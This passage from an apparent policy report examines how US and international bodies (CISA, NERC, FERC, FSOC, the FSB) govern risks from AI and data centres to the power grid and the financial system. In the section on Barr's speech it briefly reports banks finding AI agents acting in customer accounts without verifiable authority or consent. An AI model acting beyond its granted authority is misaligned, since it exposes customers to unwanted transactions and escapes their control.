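The White House also left CISA off its new AI task force, though the agency takes part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). It will have to reach thousands of hospitals and utilities, and CISA has spent years building contacts with them.

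### Whether AI should be a sector of its own

AI is not one of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors. On 20 August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making it one, with CISA as the lead agency for the new sector's cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a very broad proposal that covers frontier models and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data centres, specialised chips and the platforms through which companies sell AI.

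Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that AI already looks like critical infrastructure because public and private services depend on it, a handful of models dominate the market, and one attack could spread through several sectors. Data centres are already targets in war, and Iranian drones have struck some of Amazon's. Maksimov prefers CISA as the lead agency because it has legal responsibility for infrastructure and experience with problems that cross industries.

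Designation would give the new sector a lead agency with the duties in the 2021 law, and probably a council through which AI companies could talk to the government. It would not by itself legally require a company to test a model or fix a flaw.

The practical benefits are larger. Matt Hayden, a former senior DHS official, told Johnson that the status marks an industry as one the population and economy depend on. It gives companies access to threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack, often for free. It also affects which industries agencies help first when resources are short. Designation does not create a new budget, though, so some of that help might be diverted from water companies and hospitals, which have far less money than the big AI companies.

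Hayden expects at least the frontier models to be treated as critical infrastructure eventually, but he sees difficulties. Existing sectors such as information technology might already be able to cover them, and the space and cloud industries have made similar requests. He also expects agencies to fight over who would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have become prominent in AI policy under Trump.

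Overlap with existing sectors seems the more serious objection to a separate AI sector. Chips already fall under manufacturing, data centres under information technology, and their electricity under energy. A separate sector could bring these together, or it could give each company one more agency to answer to. CISA's staff losses weaken the case for putting it in charge of the sector now, although any other agency would have to build the experience CISA already has.

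The proposal also deals mainly with protecting AI from attackers. It would do less about criminals who use AI to attack a hospital or about a utility that installs an unreliable model. The EPA and the other sector agencies would still have to handle those risks.

### The Carnegie study

The Carnegie Endowment study *Load-Bearing*, published on 3 December 2026, argues that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Pendleton and colleagues, who worked on the study for a year, blame a reflexive dislike of regulation in the United States and a widespread wish to lock in American dominance of the technology. Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the study, used to run the CISA centre that later produced the 2023 list of AI dangers.

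Reviewing one sector at a time can easily miss the two-way dependence between AI and infrastructure that the study describes. The 2024 assessments started from the uses of AI within each sector, so an energy assessment might consider what happens if a grid company's forecasting model fails. But a power cut could also shut down the data centre that runs the model. The grid company would then lose its forecasts just when it needed them to restore power, which would keep the data centre offline for longer. Someone looking only at the model, or only at the data centre's electricity supply, would underestimate the damage.

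Pendleton and colleagues recommend that what engineers and regulators already know about introducing new technology into vital systems be applied to AI now. They address their recommendations to all branches of federal and state government and to companies. They think current investment in AI can cover the cost of making it more resilient, but that the opportunity is limited because fixing a mistake may become too expensive once utilities have rebuilt their operations around AI.

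In an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for mapping the systems that AI depends on, strengthening them, and stress-testing them to make sure one failure does not spread. Mapping would have to come first, because nobody can test a connection they don't know about. Kolasky works for Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk services, so he has a commercial interest in some of this work, but the order of the steps is sound.

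The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, has reached a similar diagnosis. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes resilience a central aim of AI security policy. The 18 recommendations include stronger basic cybersecurity and wider use of AI to defend industrial equipment. Using more AI for defence would also increase the dependence that the Carnegie paper warns about, unless operators could still run the equipment without AI.

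Acting early may not always be better. Countries that started their Year 2000 repairs late paid much less, partly because the tools had improved. AI tools are improving quickly too, so a utility that waits might get a safer system for less money. But unlike the Year 2000 date fault, reliance on AI becomes harder to undo over time. A utility that lets AI replace its control-room staff will gradually lose the people who know how to run the plant by hand, and it can't rehire them during a blackout. Keeping manual controls and training people to use them therefore seems worth paying for now, even if utilities leave more expensive changes until later.

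## Electricity reliability rules and AI data centres

An industry body drafts the binding reliability rules for America's high-voltage electricity grid, a federal regulator approves them, and either can penalise a company that breaks them. The rules cover power plants and grid companies but not yet data centres, which have repeatedly disconnected from the grid without warning since 2022.

### How the standards became binding

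On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. The alarm software in the local utility's control room had failed, so the operators did not realise what was happening. Other lines overloaded, and by the evening about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that had helped with the Year 2000 repairs, already published standards meant to prevent such failures, but following them was voluntary. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken several of them. Their first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory and punish violations. Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to choose an organisation to write binding standards. FERC chose NERC, which has since changed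 "Council" in its name to "Corporation".

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) summarises how FERC and NERC share the work. If FERC decides that too many power plants freeze in winter, it can order NERC to write a standard by a certain date, but it cannot write one itself. Industry engineers draft the standard, companies comment and vote on it, and NERC's board adopts it. FERC then approves it or sends it back. After approval, NERC and FERC can each penalise a plant owner who ignores the standard. The 2005 act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the limit has since risen with inflation.

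NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) lists utilities, power producers, a Google employee representing large customers and a Minnesota state regulator among the members of NERC's technical committee. An official from New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel, which argues for lower bills, represents small customers. Electricity companies fund NERC through charges that they pass on to customers, so NERC doesn't need annual funding from Congress.

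The law covers the high-voltage network but not local distribution lines, and it does not let FERC or NERC order anyone to build a power plant. States regulate local utilities and the prices households pay.

### The Virginia event of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line almost at once, then tried several times to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves, as when a branch touches a line and falls off. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

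According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, data centre servers cannot tolerate such dips, so backup systems switch them to batteries and usually return them to the grid moments later. At many sites, these systems also counted the dips, and three within a minute typically moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors.

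NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counters. Each setting was reasonable for the company that chose it. The data centres' owners could consider the evening a success because their computers kept running. An article in POWER Magazine argues that this is why the industry was slow to see a problem.

A sudden loss of demand can endanger a grid, because the grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use. The generators turn in step, which keeps the current alternating 60 times a second. When a lot of demand vanishes, the surplus energy speeds up the generators and the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Power plants can reduce their output, but some may already be running at their minimum. If frequency or voltage rises far enough, plants disconnect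 to protect themselves, which can leave the grid with too little power.

In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, well short of that, and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. The size of the loss worried NERC because grid operators had always planned for a big power station to fail suddenly, but not for this much demand to disconnect at once.

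NERC found that all of the 1,500 megawatts came from data centres but gave no figure for AI. AI's share cannot be determined, because data centres also run websites, payment systems and company records, and the settings that caused the loss protect any kind of server. AI matters more to future risk because it is a major reason companies are building so many data centres. Training a model may also create a separate problem, since thousands of chips can start and pause together. NERC has seen data centres and similar users cause large swings on the grid within seconds, though it did not attribute them to AI.

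### The response from NERC and FERC

NERC set up a task force on large users of electricity in August 2024 and published its review of the Virginia event in January 2025. The next month, about another 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid in the same area. In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies an alert with recommended practices, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for dealing with data centres.

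On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. It was only the third in the organisation's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies. These include collecting the backup-power settings of each data centre, studying what would happen if several disconnected together, testing new sites before they open, and making sure control rooms can reach them directly. NERC also wanted the companies to record what each site is for, including AI training, so future reviews may be able to estimate AI's share.

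Grid companies had to answer 33 questions about the seven actions by 3 August, but they faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) pointed out that the alert also had no direct effect on data centres. NERC could ask a utility to obtain a data centre's settings but could not ask the data centre to change them.

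On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by 31 December 2026, together with rules for registering data centres, which would make the standards binding on them. FERC agreed with NERC that the matter was urgent and said it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". A plan for the next set of standards is due by 1 March 2027.

Six days later Virginia had a much bigger event. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service, and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to their own generators. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, measured a net fall in demand of about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its system's total. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, less than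 the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

The July 2026 event was more than twice as large as the one in 2024, and it is more worrying for other reasons too. In 2024 most of the demand disconnected only after three dips, but this time a single fault seems to have been enough, so changing the counters would not solve the problem. The second wave was also a small chain reaction, in which the first data centres to disconnect created the conditions that made others disconnect. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said data centres "should not disconnect from the grid."

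In August, NERC (2026) published drafts of the first three reliability standards for data centres. One covers how data centres connect to the grid and what technical data they supply, another covers how they communicate with grid operators, and the third covers how they coordinate their protective equipment and record disturbances. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, ahead of the deadline (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC still has to approve it.

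NERC's rules do not yet include a *ride-through* requirement, which would make a site stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve its own rules for keeping data centres connected (PJM, 2026). MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, proposed separate reliability requirements in September (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). Texas already has a standard, and the first data centres built to it are about to open.

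### Connecting data centres quickly

While NERC was working on reliability, the federal government was trying to connect data centres faster. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large users to the high-voltage grid. On 18 June 2026 FERC issued show-cause orders, which require grid operators to justify their existing rules or change them.

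Five regional operators answered in November. PJM proposed to study new large users and new power plants together in a year-long review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Others focused on making costs clearer, customers who agree to cut their demand when power is short, and "bring your own capacity", where a data centre arranges new supply to cover its needs.

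FERC has competing aims. Marshall and Tamborrino (2026) reported in *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability* that on the day FERC ordered the reliability standards, its commissioners also pressed PJM to act more urgently to meet future demand for power.

Developers mostly want speed, because a data centre full of expensive chips earns nothing until it has power. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, by the law firm Steptoe, warned them about the burden of new standards and the risk of FERC penalties. But some people in the industry want firm rules. Alan Cooper, who runs the energy company ON.energy, argues that Texas has protected reliability without slowing construction (Cooper, 2026, *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*). His company sells power equipment to data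 centres, so it would gain from such rules. The Texas sites had also not yet opened when he wrote, so they had not been through a real fault.

Utilities earn money on the lines and substations they build for new customers, but they also get blamed for blackouts. Kim Greene, the head of Georgia Power, told NERC's board in February that the industry needed to move faster than in the past. Greene also acknowledged fears about handling such large customers.

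States have traditionally decided how local utilities connect customers, and state regulators have generally resisted giving FERC more of that power. Some states have acted themselves, including Texas, where Senate Bill 6 can require large users to reduce demand in an emergency.

Consumer advocates mainly worry about who pays. A utility might spend $300 million on lines for a data centre and expect to recover the money over 30 years. If the company leaves after ten, other customers have to pay the remaining cost unless the contract says otherwise. Advocates therefore tend to favour long contracts and advance payments. A data centre that brings its own power supply would put less pressure on electricity prices, but households could still have to pay for its lines.

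Building enough power plants for AI will be slow and expensive whatever the rules are. Keeping data centres connected during a fault is much easier, and in some cases may only require different settings. If it requires different equipment, installing it is cheapest during construction. David Souder of PJM said that requirements have to be in place before a data centre connects. Any site that opens before then may need expensive changes later, or an exemption.

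### Strengths and gaps of the system

NERC has more technical knowledge than most of the bodies that deal with AI risk. Its engineers used voltage records accurate to a thousandth of a second and interviews with the owners to trace the 2024 event to a particular counter in the data centres' equipment. By contrast, none of the sector agencies' AI assessments evaluated the level of risk. NERC's standards also carry penalties, and FERC can set a deadline when the industry is slow.

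The weak point is how long the rules take to draft. PJM had the same trouble with wind and solar plants, which used to disconnect during minor faults, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. FERC ordered binding standards for such plants in 2023, but was still dealing with the second batch of standards in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). That August, Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas, listed a related project as on hold. NERC has moved much faster on data centres, taking about five months from starting a draft to the final ballot. Even so, a ride-through rule in 2027 would come about three years after the first Virginia event, and the largest loss has already more than doubled since that event.

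The registration rules also leave out smaller data centres. NERC's first proposal in April covered sites using at least 20 megawatts and connected at 60 kilovolts or more. The version that passed the ballot raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. This spares small operators paperwork, but small sites can fail together. Thirty data centres of 40 megawatts each, with the same backup settings, could take 1,200 megawatts off the grid at once, nearly as much as disconnected on the third dip in 2024, and none of them would have to register. Regional rules might not cover them either, since the Midwest operator's proposal also starts at 50 megawatts. NERC could cover some of these sites by lowering its threshold again, but states would probably remain responsible for those on local distribution lines.

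## Financial stability councils and AI

In the United States, separate federal agencies supervise banks, credit unions, stock markets and derivatives, while the states supervise insurers. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings the heads of these agencies together to look for dangers to the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) does similar work among countries. Both grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, and both have now made AI a priority.

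### What regulators missed in 2008

Before 2008, each regulator mostly checked whether the firms it supervised were sound. The insurance group AIG had sold banks around the world protection against losses on securities backed by American mortgages. State officials supervised its insurance companies and a small savings-bank regulator supervised the parent company, but nobody was responsible for assessing what would happen to the banks if AIG could not pay. When house prices collapsed, AIG ran out of cash, and the government committed about $182 billion to rescue it.

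The financial crisis also crossed borders. The investment bank Lehman Brothers ran much of its business through London, so when the parent company failed in New York, hedge funds had assets frozen in Britain. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, created the FSB to monitor risks that could spread from country to country (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The FSB began work in 2009, and Congress set up FSOC the following year in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis.

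### FSOC's members and powers

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten voting members: the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council; the heads of eight federal financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve; and an independent insurance expert, though no such expert signed the report. Five nonvoting members, including three state regulators, advise the council. No member represents CISA, the energy regulators or the intelligence agencies.

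FSOC's strongest power is *designation*. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter standards, but only if they find that its financial distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

The council can also formally recommend that a regulator tighten its rules. The regulator must then comply or explain in writing why it won't, but the council has rarely used this power. Its most regular output is an annual report to Congress on emerging threats, with recommendations.

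FSOC relies on its members for information and on the Office of Financial Research, which can demand data from financial companies. Fees on the largest banks pay for both the office and the council. A statute created FSOC, so a president can change its priorities but can't abolish it.

These powers do not extend to the companies that make AI. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the council designate a company only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. An AI developer or cloud provider falls far below that threshold, even if every large bank depends on it. An investment fund that lends heavily to data centres could qualify.

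### MetLife and the unused power

In 2013 and 2014 FSOC designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's lending arm. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal district court cancelled its designation. According to the minutes of FSOC's December 2025 meeting, the court found that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious financial trouble, had not adequately specified and measured how that trouble would threaten the wider system, and had not considered what designation would cost the company (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025).

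FSOC and MetLife disagreed about what designation is for. FSOC focused on the consequences of failure. AIG had looked healthy too, so if MetLife's failure would do enough damage, the government should supervise it closely, however unlikely that failure seemed. A public finding that an insurer was likely to fail might also frighten its customers into leaving. MetLife argued that almost any large company looks dangerous if officials simply assume that it collapses. Closer supervision and extra capital cost money, some of which policyholders would eventually pay.

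Both sides had a valid point, but the lack of a likelihood estimate was a weakness, and the infrastructure agencies' AI assessments had the same weakness eight years later.

The council cancelled the other three designations over the next few years. It has since rewritten its guidance on designation each time the presidency changed parties.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | Proposal described in December 2025 |
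|---|---|---|---|
| Look at risky activities before singling out companies | Yes | Not a priority | Yes |
| Compare costs and benefits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimate how likely the company is to get into trouble | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a threat | "Severe" | Lower threshold | As in 2019 |

The new proposal also adds a way for council members to vote to ask an agency in writing to deal with a risk, which would be less formal than the rarely used recommendation. It adds an "off-ramp" for companies under review, a list of steps a company could take within a set time to avoid designation. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's meeting on 15 July 2026, members heard a presentation on the public comments and were still working towards a final version.

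The off-ramp has some merit. General Electric got out of its designation in 2016 by selling most of its lending business, which suggests that the power to designate can change a company's behaviour. A clear list of steps might have achieved the same result sooner.

But the record suggests that a council of this kind struggles to use a strong power at all. Losing in court made members cautious, though the law wasn't the only obstacle. Officials removed most of the hurdles to designation in November 2023, then designated no companies in the 14 months before the administration changed. Designation antagonizes a large company to prevent a disaster that may never happen, and it requires votes from several agency heads who have their own priorities.

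If FSOC became worried about a fund that had lent too much to AI data centres, its staff would, under the proposed guidance, first examine such lending across the whole market and ask the relevant regulators to act. If that failed, they would estimate the fund's chance of distress, weigh the costs and benefits of designating it for Federal Reserve supervision, and give it a chance to avoid designation. Each step is reasonable, but AI companies could borrow much more before the process ended.

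### Four ways AI could unsettle finance

Mythos made the danger of cyberattack urgent. A bank can usually absorb the loss when a thief empties some accounts. Altering or locking a big bank's records does more harm, because other banks can no longer tell what it owes them. They may hold back payments until they know, so an attack on just one bank can leave other banks' customers short of money.

Shared suppliers can cause the same trouble without an attacker. Suppose each of five banks has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If each runs its own systems and the outages are independent, the chance that all five have one in the same year is 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 312 million. If all five instead depend on one supplier that has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, they all go down together about once in 50 years.

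| | Five independent systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five banks have an outage in a year | About 1 in 312 million | 2% |
| Chance that at least one has an outage | 9.6% | 2% |
| Average number of bank outages a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each bank's own risk is the same in both columns, so a bank that considers only itself has no reason to object to the shared supplier and might even prefer it. If the supplier had only a 0.1% chance of failing, every bank would be 20 times safer than before, but the chance of losing all five together would still be more than 300,000 times higher than with separate systems. Seeing this problem requires looking at the banks as a group, which is the job Congress gave FSOC.

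Real banks were never fully independent, since they share power grids, telephone networks and operating systems. So the true gap is smaller than in the example, but a supplier failure that affects every customer is still far more likely than several unrelated failures in the same year.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). If many traders use a few models trained on much the same data, bad news may lead them all to sell at once. The resulting price drop could act as more bad news and trigger further selling.

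This has happened without AI. On 19 October 1987 American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, partly because many large investors used the same computer-driven strategy of selling as prices fell. With AI, somebody could also deliberately feed false information to a widely used model. But Barr said in November 2026 that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade on its own, so this danger is mostly in the future.

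Debt-funded AI investment can do harm even if the technology works. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, and disappointing demand cuts its value to $6 billion. If shareholders paid for all of it, they bear the whole $4 billion loss. If the company borrowed $8 billion of the cost, the shareholders lose their $2 billion and the lenders stand to lose another $2 billion. Lenders with losses may lend less to everyone, including businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

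EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank (ECB), sees AI funding spreading from shares into debt. If expectations for AI fell, investors might pull their money out of funds that hold AI assets, forcing the funds to sell in a falling market. Barr compared the borrowing with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than customers would soon pay for. Much of the cable proved useful later, but many of the companies had gone bankrupt by then.

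Concern that an AI bubble could threaten financial stability has grown quickly. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported on 19 November that the ECB and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee had both drawn attention to the risk.

These four dangers can also worsen one another. For instance, a long outage at a big cloud provider could reduce investors' confidence in companies that had borrowed heavily to expand in cloud computing.

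### Barr on AI agents and bank runs

An AI agent is a program that can act for its user as well as answer questions. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech given in Milan on 16 November 2026, Governor Barr (2026) considered what might happen when such agents manage people's bank accounts. He noted that it was his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI.

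A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If enough customers fear that it will fail and withdraw their money, the withdrawals can make it fail. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Until now, every customer has had to notice the danger, decide to leave and make the transfer.

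Barr argued that agents could do all of this by themselves. They might detect signs of strain, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move deposits before the bank or its supervisors could react. A run could be over in minutes, according to Now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). Representative Bill Foster had warned federal regulators at a House hearing on 4 June that with such agents Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds rather than hours, and said they should come up with a plan, Banking Dive reported.

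The search for better interest rates may matter as much as fear of a bank failing. The US government insures deposits up to $250,000, so most households have little reason to pull their money out of a weak bank. But insurance gives them no reason to stay at a healthy bank that pays 1% when another pays 4%. Many people stay because moving is a chore. If AI agents moved the money for them, banks could lose a cheap and steady source of funding without any panic.

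Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that agents will move everybody's deposits any time soon. That sounds right for households, but less so for companies. Businesses held most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank, nearly all of it above the insurance limit, and a company treasurer has the motive and the skill to automate transfers.

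Barr said large banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authority or confirmation that the customer wanted this. He called for explicit consent to particular actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values.

Those safeguards would help against fraud and mistakes, but they wouldn't stop a run in which every customer had authorized an agent to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. A bank needs enough cash, or assets it has already arranged to borrow against, to meet such a fast outflow. It could also slow large transfers, but customers who heard about the delay might respond by withdrawing their money.

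### FSOC's AI working group

In December 2025 FSOC announced a working group on AI. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the council's staff work, gave it three aims:

- help the member agencies use AI in their own supervision;
- find regulations that get in the way of financial firms using AI responsibly;
- assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability.

The last aim covers the possibility that investment outpaces use, along with problems in markets, effects on jobs, and dependence on credit, energy and supply chains. This list is broader than the one the infrastructure agencies had for their 2024 assessments. But the first two aims are to increase the use of AI in finance, and the council's annual report covered AI under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability".

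The working group learns from industry through roundtables that the council holds with the Treasury's AI Transformation Office. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* lists their topics as strategy and governance, valuable uses of AI, cybersecurity and risk management, and financial stability. The first roundtable took place on 4 March 2026.

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke at the roundtable on cybersecurity. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, she said that AI tools were evolving much earlier than many people had expected, which made the risks and benefits more tangible.

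At the fourth roundtable, on 19 May, banks, insurers and technology firms asked for clear and flexible rules no stricter for AI than for people doing the same work, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Some wanted supervisors to count good use of AI in a bank's favour, and some asked for more time to report activity that new AI tools uncovered. They also asked regulators to start a discussion about who pays when an AI agent makes a bad purchase or transfer.

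These requests are useful, and the question of who pays needs an answer. But the participants were mostly companies that sell AI, use it or both. A roundtable like this is a good way to learn which rules banks find burdensome. It is less likely to reveal that several banks depend on the same supplier, because each bank may know only about its own contracts.

FSOC's separate work on crisis preparedness may help more here. In 2025 the council and the Treasury office that handles cybersecurity for the financial sector held a joint *tabletop exercise*, in which participants talk through their response to an invented crisis. At the July 2026 meeting, members heard about another exercise, on geopolitical risk. These exercises can expose practical gaps, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the cloud provider.

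### Growth as a form of stability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has broadened what the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) means by financial stability. In the council's annual report, he noted that the Dodd-Frank Act never defined the term. Officials had usually understood it as preventing disruptions to credit, payments and other financial services. Bessent wrote that preventing disruptions was important but not enough, because stability also depends on long-term economic growth and economic security.

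The argument is that when incomes rise, existing debts become easier to repay, so fewer loans go bad and banks earn more to cover their losses. Regulators tend to judge the burden of each new rule separately and rarely add up the total, so too many rules can slow growth and weaken the system they were supposed to protect. On economic security, Bessent argued that a country that can no longer maintain its living standards may also become financially unstable.

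Bessent applied this to AI at the December meeting, criticising a "short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" and asking agencies to remove rules that discourage banks from experimenting. There is a good case for some of this. Participants in the May roundtable said they were unsure how the rules applied to AI tools for cybersecurity. Caution makes a bank less safe if attackers use the newest models while the bank's lawyers are still deciding whether its defenders may use them.

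Adding economic security also lets FSOC examine things that financial regulators used to leave to others, such as the energy and chips that AI depends on. That is an improvement because AI risk involves so many departments, although it would be more convincing if someone responsible for energy sat on the council.

Barr is the best-known critic inside the system. In November 2025 he said he worried that the United States would let the "pendulum swing too far" and lower its guardrails, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). But he has also said that AI in banking could widen access to financial services and make them more efficient.

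State attorneys general took a harder line in September 2026, warning Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, while the attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, had confirmed one example at the May roundtable. Regulators had just revised their guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to check the models they rely on, and Gould said it was not meant for generative or agentic AI. This is partly sensible, because supervisors developed such checks for models like credit-scoring formulas, which give the same answer each time, and the checks are poorly suited to an agent that writes its own plan. But a bank that lets an agent approve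 payments needs to test it more carefully than a formula. Until there is replacement guidance, examiners have only their general powers to keep banks sound.

Growth and stability probably support each other in the long run, but they can conflict during a boom. Borrowing to build data centres raises growth this year and may cause defaults in three years. FSOC was supposed to be a place where officials could argue for restraining such borrowing, even when that was unpopular, but they now have to argue against growth in a council that counts growth as part of stability.

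### How finance authorities responded to Mythos

Financial officials issued warnings soon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In May, the Bank of England, Britain's Treasury and its Financial Conduct Authority told firms to strengthen their ability to prevent, detect and contain attacks (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) discussed the matter in London on 1 June. Its members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international institutions and groups of regulators, and its chair is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. In a statement on the meeting, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said powerful frontier models might sharply increase cyber risks. It added that repairing software was important but could "add to problems if rushed or poorly executed".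 Five months later, American banks blamed their outages on rushed or poorly executed software repairs.

*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also suggested that officials had not been ready. Breeden told a conference in Portugal in late June that central banks had to ensure "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability."

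Bailey then wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. His previous two letters had focused on the Middle East conflict and private credit rather than AI, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. He warned that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across the whole system, especially because so many firms rely on a few service providers.

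He asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for disruption that hits many companies at once. They should be able to restore important systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines when they can't trust anything on the old ones. Rehearsing this is slow and expensive, but a bank can't know whether its backups work until it has tried.

In his letter, Bailey also asked governments to prioritize the safe release and deployment of AI models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He warned that investors' growing use of borrowed money, combined with high prices and optimism about AI, could worsen a fall in the markets. On the day the FSB published the letter, Randall (2026) reported that Canada's banking supervisor and the American brokerage industry's self-regulator had also raised concerns about AI.

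In October the FSB published 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, which the United States had requested as that year's G20 president. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led the work, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). Under some of the practices, a firm's directors should match its use of AI to the risks it is willing to take and make clear who is responsible. Others cover matters such as human oversight, explaining the AI's decisions and managing dependence on outside suppliers.

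FSB members met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026). Members said that advanced AI models had increased the risks to the financial system, and they discussed further work on keeping services running and on AI and fraud. They were also concerned that borrowing to pay for AI had surged and that borrowers might default, whereas a year earlier they had worried mainly about the high prices of AI shares. AI is among the FSB's priorities for 2027, and the full work plan is due early that year.

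### What the FSB can get countries to do

The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* points out that the FSB cannot compel anyone. It can publish warnings and standards and check which countries have followed them. National authorities decide whether to turn a standard into a rule, so a bank can ignore the 12 sound practices unless its supervisor adopts them.

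International coordination through the Financial Stability Board (FSB) can work. Every year the FSB publishes a list of the world's most important banks, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. Coordination was easier because the regulators had all lived through the 2008 financial crisis, the list was short, and each country could see whether the others were doing their part.

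The FSB has had less success with crypto-assets. In October 2025 it reviewed how countries had carried out its recommendations and found serious gaps and inconsistencies, particularly for stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against an ordinary currency). These differences meant businesses could choose the country with the weakest rules.

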